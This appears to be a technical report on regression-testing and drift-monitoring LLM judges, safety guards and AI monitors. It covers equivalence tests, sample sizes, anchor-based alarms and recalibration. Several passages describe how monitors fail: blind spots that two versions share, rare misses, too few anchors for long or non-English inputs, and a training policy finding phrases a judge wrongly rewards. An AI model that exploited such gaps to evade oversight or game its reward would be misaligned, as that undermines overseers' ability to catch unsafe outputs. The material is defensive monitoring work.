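Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, show that the effect of a model upgrade can depend on the prompt. Their judges graded search results for relevance from 0 to 3. One prompt had the judge grade each passage directly, and the other had it rate how well the passage answered a list of questions. On one test set, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under the question-based prompt. An owner who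 tested the new model with one prompt but used it with the other would have been wrong about whether the upgrade improved agreement.

For each model family, Yu and colleagues had the earliest version write the questions and then kept them fixed, so that only the grading could change. This helps find the cause of a difference between versions. But if a judge writes its own rubrics in use, the owner also needs to test it writing rubrics and grading with them, since a new version may write different rubrics.

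*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a datasheet for recording these details. Its 45 questions cover the judge's version, size and settings, the date of access, the prompt, the hard cases in the test set, and plans for maintaining or retiring the system. A completed card identifies the judge, but a regression test is still needed because none of the questions covers a comparison with the previous version.

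### Running the old version twice

Some verdicts change between runs even when nobody has modified the overseer, so the owner should run both the old and new versions at least twice on the test items. The owner should also restart the server and rearrange the batches between runs, since either can change verdicts. If two runs of the old version differ on 1% of verdicts and the old and new versions differ on 4%, the modification caused most of the changes. If the two old runs differ on 3.5%, the modification probably caused few of them.

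Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, with response caching switched off. With caching on, the server may return the saved verdict.

Tests should compare individual verdicts between runs, not just scores. Yu and colleagues count a regression whenever the old version gave the correct grade and the new one did not. Going from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 improved agreement with humans on both test sets, but the regression rate was 5.7%. To check for noise, they ran each of the related Gemini Flash models three times, and the standard deviation of overall agreement was below 0.1 points. But many verdicts can change without affecting overall agreement, so we can't tell from this check how much of the 5.7% was noise.

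A very consistent judge can also be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability (0.992) of the judges Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one of the two slots about 69% of the time.

### Choosing the test items

No single collection of items can reveal every kind of change. A full test needs at least these six:

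| Test items | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random items from the real task, with human labels | Lower accuracy, a change in severity |
| Close calls | Losses that easy items would dilute |
| The same items at several lengths | Missed content in long inputs, drift on short ones |
| Items from every earlier domain and language | Forgetting |
| Pairs that differ in one irrelevant feature | New or stronger biases |
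| Unsafe items and harmless lookalikes, at the working threshold | Missed threats, a flooded review queue |

When the change is quantization, the old version's margins are a good guide to which verdicts will change. In *The Vulnerability Window*, a pair whose verdict changed had a smaller margin than a pair whose verdict stayed the same about 93% of the time. The effects of a new model version may be harder to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would identify which correct answers a newer model would get wrong, and found none that worked universally. The study covers models that answer questions, not judges, but it is a reason to keep a large random sample in the test. Churn among close calls will overstate churn in general, so the owner should report the two separately.

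For the length test, the owner can add harmless padding to short items with known labels, covering lengths from the shortest inputs to the longest the overseer will accept. The earlier-domain items should include answers from older models if the judge still grades such answers.

The bias probes should cover at least answer order, padding, and answers from the judge's teacher model or from models in the judge's family. Probes for order and padding need no human labels, because the correct response to each edit is known. Probes for favoring related models do need them, because the judge may prefer a related model's answer when that answer is actually better.

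*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) includes another behavioural test, in which a judge compares pairs of functionally equivalent code and should call each pair a tie. All three judge configurations did so on all 96 pairs. A judge that called everything a tie would also pass, so the study set a minimum score for usefulness as well. The code came from eight simple templates, so the test is only a basic check.

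*Noise-Response Calibration* instead adds increasing noise to the input and tests whether the judge's performance falls, as it should. Performance fell predictably on text but did not decline significantly on most tabular datasets. If a new version's performance holds steady while the text becomes unreadable, the new version may be relying on something other than the content.

### Reporting results by slice

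The owner should report results for each slice of the test, such as a single language, domain or length range. The most useful figures are churn (with gains and losses counted separately), unsafe recall, the false positive rate and the expected calibration error (ECE).

Raw agreement with human labels is less useful because it depends on how common each label is. If 95% of the items in a slice are harmless, a guard that never flags anything agrees with 95% of the labels. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges they tested, so a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of roughly 0.5.

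They also recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Their protocol validates one judge at a time, though, so two versions of a judge could both pass it and still disagree on many items.

Chance alone raises ECE, especially in small slices, because ECE averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. With ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated judge that is right about 80% of the time would have an ECE of about 3 points on 1,000 items and about 7 points on 200. A rise from 3 points to 7 may therefore mean only that the second test was smaller. The owner should measure both versions on the same items, and can resample those items many times to see how much the difference between the two ECEs varies.

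### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Regression tests often find no statistically significant difference between the versions, but this may only mean that they included too few cases. If 12 of 200 verdicts change, 6 from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.00. It gives the same p-value if 60 of 1,000 verdicts change and split 30 to 30, but the second result is much better evidence that accuracy has stayed about the same.

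An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by more than a tolerance Δ, and requires evidence against it. The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the new version is worse by Δ or more, and the other whether it is better by Δ or more. If d is the measured change in accuracy and SE its standard error, both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance:

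−Δ < d − 1.645 · SE and d + 1.645 · SE < Δ

With a tolerance of 2 points, the larger example passes because its interval is about −1.3 to +1.3. The smaller one fails because its interval is about −2.8 to +2.8.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used both kinds of test to check that the edits in its bias probes had not changed the quality of the answers. People rated 250 pairs for each type of edit on a 5-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. An ordinary test found no significant difference from 3 on any measure (the lowest p-value was 0.086). The researchers did not treat this as proof of equal quality, so they also applied an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.30 points, fixed in advance. All eight measures passed.

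The tolerance has to come from the application. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it as a fraction of the variability among human annotators, for example 0.5 or 0.8. This bases the tolerance on measured human disagreement, but it allows the largest changes where people disagree most, which may be too generous for a safety check. The tolerance also has to be chosen before the results are known, because any result can pass if the tolerance is chosen afterwards. For this reason, Zhang and Yang use the term "exclusion bounds" when they report the smallest tolerance that each of their comparisons would have passed.

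An owner who hopes for an improvement should usually test for non-inferiority instead, which uses only the first of the two tests, so a better version can pass. In simulations comparing language models with human annotators, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that a model that was better than the humans passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time and the equivalence test only 3.0% of the time. Equivalence is the right standard when old and new scores will appear on the same chart, because an improvement in the judge could then look like a change in the models it grades.

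### How many items to use

To find the standard error of the change in accuracy, give each item a value of +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the change in accuracy. When gains and losses are nearly balanced, the variance of one value is about equal to the share of items that aren't zero. For a pairwise judge this share is the churn, so

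SE ≈ √(churn / n)

where n is the number of items. The table gives the resulting 90% margin of error, in percentage points:

| Churn | 200 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±1.6 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.3 |
| 4% | ±2.3 | ±1.5 | ±1.0 | ±0.5 |
| 10% | ±3.7 | ±2.3 | ±1.6 | ±0.7 |

The approximation is rough when only a few verdicts change. At 4% churn, a test of 200 items has about eight changed verdicts, so an exact method is safer. The items should also be independent. If a test has 200 questions with five answer pairs each, its effective sample size may be closer to 200 than to 1,000.

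The margin of error needs to be narrower than the tolerance, because if the two were equal, even a version with no true change would almost always fail. At 4% churn, an equivalence test needs about 860 items for a tolerance of 2 points, or 3,400 for 1 point, to have an 80% chance of passing a version whose true accuracy hasn't changed. A non-inferiority test needs about 620 and 2,500 items for the same tolerances.

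Measuring churn takes fewer items than measuring a change in accuracy. *The Vulnerability Window* recommends 200 to 500 problems, enough to predict churn on similar material to within about one percentage point. With 200 items and 4% churn, sampling error alone would produce an error of roughly that size.

Recall needs a separate calculation because only unsafe items count toward it. If 0.1% of a service's conversations are unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, which is far too few, so the owner has to collect unsafe items deliberately. If verdicts change on 10% of the unsafe items, the margin of error for the change in recall is about 5 points with 100 unsafe items and about 1.6 points with 1,000.

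Requiring a new version to pass a non-inferiority test on every slice makes it harder for a good version to pass as slices are added. With ten independent slices and an 80% chance of passing each, even an unchanged overseer would pass all ten only 11% of the time. The owner doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because extra slices can't make it easier for a bad version to pass. But to keep good versions from failing so often, it makes sense to choose a few slices whose failure would block the change, give them plenty of items, and use the rest to guide further testing.

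### Labelling only the changed verdicts

Only the pairs on which the old and new versions of a pairwise judge disagree affect the change in accuracy, so the owner needs new labels only for those pairs. If the versions disagree on 4% of a 1,000-pair test, the owner needs 40 new labels.

Labelling only the pairs on which the verdict changed makes much larger tests practical. An owner could run both versions on 10,000 unlabelled pairs and have people label the roughly 400 on which they disagree, for a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Labelling 400 random pairs would take the same effort and give a margin of about 1.6 points.

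The labellers shouldn't know which version gave which verdict. They also need to be accurate, because many of the changed items will be close calls that people find difficult too. If the true split is 30 losses and 10 gains but one label in five is wrong, the expected split is 26 to 14, and the measured net loss shrinks from 20 to 12. Labelling errors therefore make a damaging change look less harmful than it is, so it is worth having two or three people label each changed item.

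The owner can't measure the judge's overall accuracy or calibration by labelling only the items whose verdicts changed. For a guard, these labels show how many unsafe items it newly catches or newly misses, but calculating the change in recall also requires an estimate of the total number of unsafe items. The owner still needs a fully labelled anchor set, though it can be much smaller than the unlabelled test set.

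### Withhold, rescore or calibrate

Zhang and Yang propose a rule for judges that give scores. It uses labelled anchors from the real task, some clean and some flawed, and applies three checks in order, for the three ways in which a new version's scores can change:

| Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
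| Changed order | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either version agrees with itself | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Shifted origin | The versions put more than 10% of items on different sides of the pass mark | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

They estimate that the whole test takes about 200 calls to the judges, which is about right for 48 anchors scored twice by each version. In their later trials, each version scored every anchor three times, which took 288 calls.

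The thresholds were set partly after the results for the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges were seen, so an independent test has to come from the two later pairs of judges. When GPT-5.4 was replaced with GPT-5.5, the separation between clean and flawed anchors remained large (3.5 standard deviations before and 3.1 after), but the two versions put 12.5% of anchors on opposite sides of the pass mark, so the rule required calibration. Between DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, the separation rose from 1.8 to 2.1 standard deviations and the disagreement was 16.7%, so the rule required calibration there too.

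A check on 220 more proposals supported the diagnosis for GPT. Calibrating on the anchors cut disagreement about the pass mark from 33% to 19%. It could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because this kind of calibration preserves the order of the old scores. Zhang and Yang did not repeat this check for DeepSeek.

The trials leave much of the rule untested. Both ended in calibration, so neither tested the decision to withhold a judge or to rescore. The thresholds set before the trials covered only separation and the pass mark, not the ranking. If Zhang and Yang had applied the ranking check as written, GPT would have failed it, because rank agreement on the anchors was 0.85 between single runs of the two versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same version. The Qwen replacement, which they describe as mainly a shifted origin, would have failed too.

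The ranking check as written is probably too strict, because almost any real change in the judge would trigger it if the measurements were precise enough. A better version would set a tolerance in advance, such as allowing rank agreement to fall up to 0.10 below the level between repeated runs. The 0.10 is only an illustration, and the right tolerance depends on how much a changed ranking would matter.

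The check for lost resolution seems more dependable, as long as the owner uses both of its triggers. Separation alone can miss a collapsed judge. Mistral 3.2 had a separation of 0.24, just under the threshold, and resampling the anchors put it below the threshold only about half the time. At two other temperature settings its separation was 0.44 and 0.57, which would have passed. But at every setting about 90% of its scores were identical, so the other trigger would have caught it.

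Zhang and Yang also tested how few anchors the rule needs. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full 48 at least 94% of the time. For the GPT pair, whose disagreement was close to the 10% threshold, smaller sets agreed with the full set only about 70% of the time. Zhang and Yang recommend about 24 anchors for judges that are working normally and a larger test whenever a result is near a threshold. The anchors must be chosen to include both clean and flawed items. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, they could not measure separation in 62% of the draws.

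These numbers are enough to detect a collapsed judge or a large shift in severity. They are far too small to detect a 2-point loss of accuracy or a new bias, so the rule works best as a first step before the larger tests. The rule applies only to judges that give scores. For a guard model, the owner can first reset the threshold so that the false positive rate matches the old one. If recall is then within its limit, no other fix is needed. If recall is too low only on long inputs or in one language, the owner can keep sending those items to the old guard. If it is too low in general, the owner should withhold the new guard.

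### Different limits for training and for release decisions

In training, the limits should be strictest for biases, because a policy can exploit even a small preference if it is consistent. Under the formula in the previous section, a bonus of size a for an irrelevant feature multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(a/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. To keep the multiplier below a chosen maximum M, the bonus must satisfy

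a < β · ln(M)

If β is 0.05 and the owner will accept at most a doubling of the odds, the average bonus for headings or extra length has to be below 0.035 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. If the effect of adding headings varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, an equivalence test needs about 630 probe pairs to have an 80% chance of passing a judge with no such bias. The formula describes a fully optimized policy, so it is a cautious guide for shorter training runs.

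For release decisions based on a measured violation rate, the limits should follow from the effect on that rate. If p is the true share of outputs that break the rule, then

change in reported rate = p · (change in recall) + (1 − p) · (change in false positive rate)

When the true rate p is 1%, losing 10 points of recall lowers the reported rate by only 0.1 points, while adding half a point to the false positive rate raises it by almost 0.5 points. A developer who compares releases by their reported rates therefore needs a very tight limit on changes in the false positive rate. For a guard that blocks individual outputs, the developer also needs a tight limit on lost recall, because each missed item could reach a user.

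It is less clear whether release checks or training deserve the higher bar overall. A release check is often the last safeguard, which is a good argument for being stricter there. But an owner can repeat a release check with the old judge in a few hours, while undoing a training run may mean starting again. A release check can catch the damage from a bad training judge only if it uses a different overseer, because the model may have learned exactly the mistakes that the training judge overlooks. An owner who uses the same judge for both should apply both sets of limits.

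Timing the change well can avoid some of these problems. The simplest approach is to use the same judge for a whole training run, and to rescore the previous release with the new judge before comparing it with the next release.

### Failures that the test can miss

Comparing two versions of a judge won't reveal mistakes they share. If both miss the same kind of attack, churn is zero and the new version stays within every limit on change. Only labelled items that include the attack would reveal the mistake.

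A test can also miss rare failures. A guard that catches all 300 unsafe items in a test could still miss about 1% of similar items, because a guard with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time.

Repeated testing also makes a pass less reliable. Owners often respond to a failed test by adjusting the prompt or the threshold and trying again. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Reusing the same items can be worse, because the adjustments start to fit those items. The FDA-style plans therefore use test data that developers can't see, and an owner can do the same by keeping a second set of items for the final test.

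The hardest failures to find in advance are those that appear only when a model is optimized against the judge. A judge may wrongly accept a phrase that no model in the test set writes, and a policy in training may discover it. The judge's owner can get some warning by having the current policy write 64 answers to each of several hundred questions, having the new judge pick the best answer to each, and asking people to check those picks. A short training run against the new judge, with people reading the highest-scoring answers, is a stronger test because the policy can change what it writes.

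## Checking and recalibrating a judge in use

A judge that passes its regression test can still change later. A provider can update or retire a hosted model without notice, and a colleague can edit the scoring prompt. Suppose a judge rates a customer-service assistant's answers from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.74 in a week. The scores alone don't show whether the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. If the team guesses wrong, it will either roll back an assistant that was working well or ignore a real fault.

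*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the assistant or the judge has changed. The method runs one alarm on the assistant's live answers and another on an anchor set, whose items and human labels never change. A change in the assistant can't affect the judge's scores on the anchors, so if those scores shift, the judge must have changed.

### Mixing anchors into the stream

Before monitoring starts, the current judge scores every anchor on each rubric, meaning a criterion such as helpfulness or correctness. After that, the judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five live answers. With scores and labels from 0 to 1, the gap on each anchor is

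g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree. The average gap at the start is the baseline, g₀. The method works even if the judge disagrees with people. If it has always scored 0.1 above the human labels, the baseline is 0.55, and only a move away from 0.55 counts as evidence of a change.

### Evidence that stays valid however often it is checked

Running a z-test on the most recent anchors each time a new one arrives is an unreliable way to watch the gap, because every test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li tried this, raising an alarm whenever the result was significant at the 5% level. On streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of them with one dataset and 67% with another. In the first dataset's streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

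Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher, so that the gap will be below the baseline. Each anchor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ · (g₀ − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, however often someone checks it. A stake of 100 is therefore strong evidence that the judge has changed.

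Another gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, and each rubric has its own pair of gamblers. With five rubrics there are ten gamblers, so if the alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the bet is 1, and the judge becomes 0.2 harsher on every anchor. The gap falls to 0.4, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, and the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 live answers. With the same bet, a shift of 0.05 would take 187 anchors to reach that point. The method therefore raises the bet when earlier anchor scores have moved consistently in one direction.

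### Deciding whether the system or the judge changed

The alarm on live answers accumulates evidence in a similar way. A cheap judge scores every answer and the main judge scores a sample, 30% in Li's main tests. The alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the average for any single topic and rubric has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. When Li pooled the topics, the alarm never detected a mild fault confined to one of them.

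A stricter judge lowers the scores on live answers too, so it can set off the system alarm before the anchor alarm. The rule allows for this with a guard window of W answers:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change detected |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the system alarm, or at most W answers after it | The judge changed |
| System alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the window | The system changed |

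A longer window gives the anchors more time to catch up, but the team must wait longer to attribute a real fault to the system.

### Results on two real changes

Li tested the rule on assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300 items in each stream. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were 200 anchors, and one was re-scored after every five items.

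In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge. Li calls this a silent version bump, although it also moves from Google's Pro line to its Flash line. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any rubric. The rule attributed a change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, missing the change in the other ten. Two of the 60 detections in assistant answers were probably false alarms raised before the change, because a separate comparison in the paper puts the detection rate at 97%.

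Detection was also slow, with a median delay of about 500 items. The rule never attributed the change to the system, but Li points out that this is partly because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

The other change was a harder test of the rule. A new prompt told the same judge to keep top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five rubrics for assistant answers, and by 0.10 to 0.23 for summaries. The table shows how often the rule blamed the judge:

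| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

In all the other streams, the rule identified the system as the cause. The paper's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its table lists 120 streams.

The rule did better on summaries because the larger shift set off the anchor alarm sooner. In half of the 120 streams, the system also had a real fault, and the verdict "judge" still counted as correct. A team that gets this verdict should therefore fix the judge and then check the system again.

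Using too few anchors can be worse than using none. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed, because the system alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, it did so in none of the 60. These streams used an artificial shift of 0.25 and a window of 50.

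The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points. A set-up that cost 21% by the same measure missed most faults in the system. These figures exclude the cost of human labels for the anchors, which the owner pays once.

### Changes that anchors can't reveal

Anchors can reveal a change only if it affects items like them. If 10% of the anchors involve code and the judge becomes 0.2 harsher on code alone, the average anchor score falls by only 0.02. That is smaller than the shifts on most rubrics in the Gemini replacement, which took about 500 items to detect. If no anchors involve code, their scores don't change. Likewise, short English anchors won't reveal that a guard has started missing unsafe content in long documents or in Hindi. Li pools the anchors across topics because splitting them would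 leave too few for each topic.

The bets respond only to the average gap, so they can also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. The Gemma judges in the section on newer versions had almost the same average score on the main pool but ranked the proposals quite differently. An owner can look for this kind of change by also measuring churn on the anchors.

Finally, an unchanged judge can become less accurate on newer models' answers while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. To detect this, people have to label a fresh sample of live answers from time to time. The old labels can also go out of date if the owner's idea of a good answer changes, so Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically.

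### Re-scoring 20 essays

A simpler check is enough when the owner knows or suspects that the version has changed. Sunkavalli proposes re-scoring a small fixed set of essays and using a paired t-test to compare the new scores with the saved scores for the same essays. With 20 essays, each graded three times by each version, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest of the five version changes in the essay-grading study. Detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays. These figures come from repeatedly resampling scores the study had already collected.

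The check takes only 60 calls to the new judge and no human labels. Scoring the same essays with both versions removes most of the variation due to essay quality. The score differences between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so with 20 essays the standard error of the mean difference is roughly 11 to 23 points, and shifts of 45 points or more are usually detectable.

Tracking agreement with human scores is less efficient. It had a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift (133 points) with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. It also doesn't show whether the judge became harsher or more lenient, which the owner has to know to correct the scores.

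Repeating the t-test raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with the z-test. With 52 independent weekly checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but detecting small shifts then takes more essays. Li's method or a strict threshold makes more sense for a hosted judge that could change on any day. The ordinary 20-essay test suits a single comparison after an announced update.

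### Correcting a shifted average

Once a check shows that the judge has changed, the owner can return to the old version if it's still available, re-score old items with the new one, or convert scores from one scale to the other. The simplest conversion adds or subtracts a constant. If the judge scores the anchors 50 points too low on average, the owner adds 50 to every score.

A few anchors give most of the benefit. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' typical error (root mean square) on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear map, which can also stretch or compress the scale, reached 154 with 100 anchors, but the improvement was too small to be sure of. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the anchors.

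An offset can remove a false trend, such as the 133-point drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false change to an average of 0.1 points and kept it within 13 points in 95% of simulated calibrations.

Individual decisions improved much less. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong. Grading each essay several times and averaging the scores wouldn't fix this, because the average would have the same bias as the judge.

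A constant offset also works poorly if a judge's severity depends on the essay's quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

### Why recalibration can't restore the order

Offsets and upward-sloping linear maps keep items in the same order. They can change the average score and how many items reach a pass mark, but they can't undo a change in the ranking.

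Zhang and Yang tested how well a linear map could convert the old judges' scores for research proposals into the new judges' scores. They first fitted the map on 24 anchor proposals and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It missed that target for both the Qwen and the Gemma judges. For Gemma, it widened the gap from about 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74. The old Gemma judge had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to estimate the map's slope.

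They then refitted the map 200 times on random samples from the main pool:

| Judge | Proposals in each sample | Median share of the average gap removed | Fits that removed at least two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24 | 64% | 47% |
| Qwen | 40 | 76% | 63% |
| Qwen | 80 | 81% | 77% |
| Gemma | 24 | 9% | 15% |
| Gemma | 80 | 25% | 23% |

Ordinary proposals worked better than the specially chosen anchors, and using more of them helped. Gemma's percentages slightly understate how well the map works, because Gemma's average gap was small to begin with and even a small error can exceed it.

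The map could largely correct Qwen's average, but it left most of the disagreement about individual proposals in place. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted the map on the full pool, the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores fell only from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

They also tried isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the data without assuming a straight line. In this test, an operator wanted the top 30% of proposals according to the new Qwen judge but could re-score only some of them. Isotonic calibration raised agreement with the new judge's own selection from an F1 of 0.777 to 0.833. A non-decreasing curve can't reorder the old scores, so the gain presumably came from putting old and new scores on a common scale. Re-scoring 80 to 150 proposals and combining the results with a statistical model worked better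 still, with an F1 of 0.90 to 0.94.

However, isotonic calibration did not bring individual Qwen scores closer to the new judge's. The average error was 0.85 points with it and 0.83 without it, while a linear map reduced the error to 0.81. For Gemma, every map tested did worse than leaving the scores alone. An owner should therefore test a conversion on items that weren't used to fit it, with the measure that matters for the decision. If the conversion doesn't help, re-scoring the old items is better.

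The same limit applies to a judge's stated confidence. If a judge is right on only 75% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, the owner can lower the stated confidence on those verdicts to 75%. This corrects the calibration but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### What AI developers disclose

People outside a company can't re-score its anchors, so they depend on what the company publishes about its monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring internal use of the company's models, with sections on evaluations of the automated monitoring and on its limitations.

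In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not independently test the monitors. They had less access than Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms for future reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

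The report also disclosed that a gap in a safety classifier lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Regularly sending known test items through the live system might have revealed the gap sooner, if the items were of the kind it affected.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about safety that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. For a changed monitor, a company could make such a claim briefly by stating what changed and when, and reporting the unsafe recall and false positive rate of both versions on the same frozen items.

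This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic or any other developer has a duty to re-validate a monitor after changing it. Such a duty could also appear in the system cards that companies publish with new models, or in standards for internal controls. Without one, an evaluation in a risk report is evidence only about the version of the monitor that the company tested.
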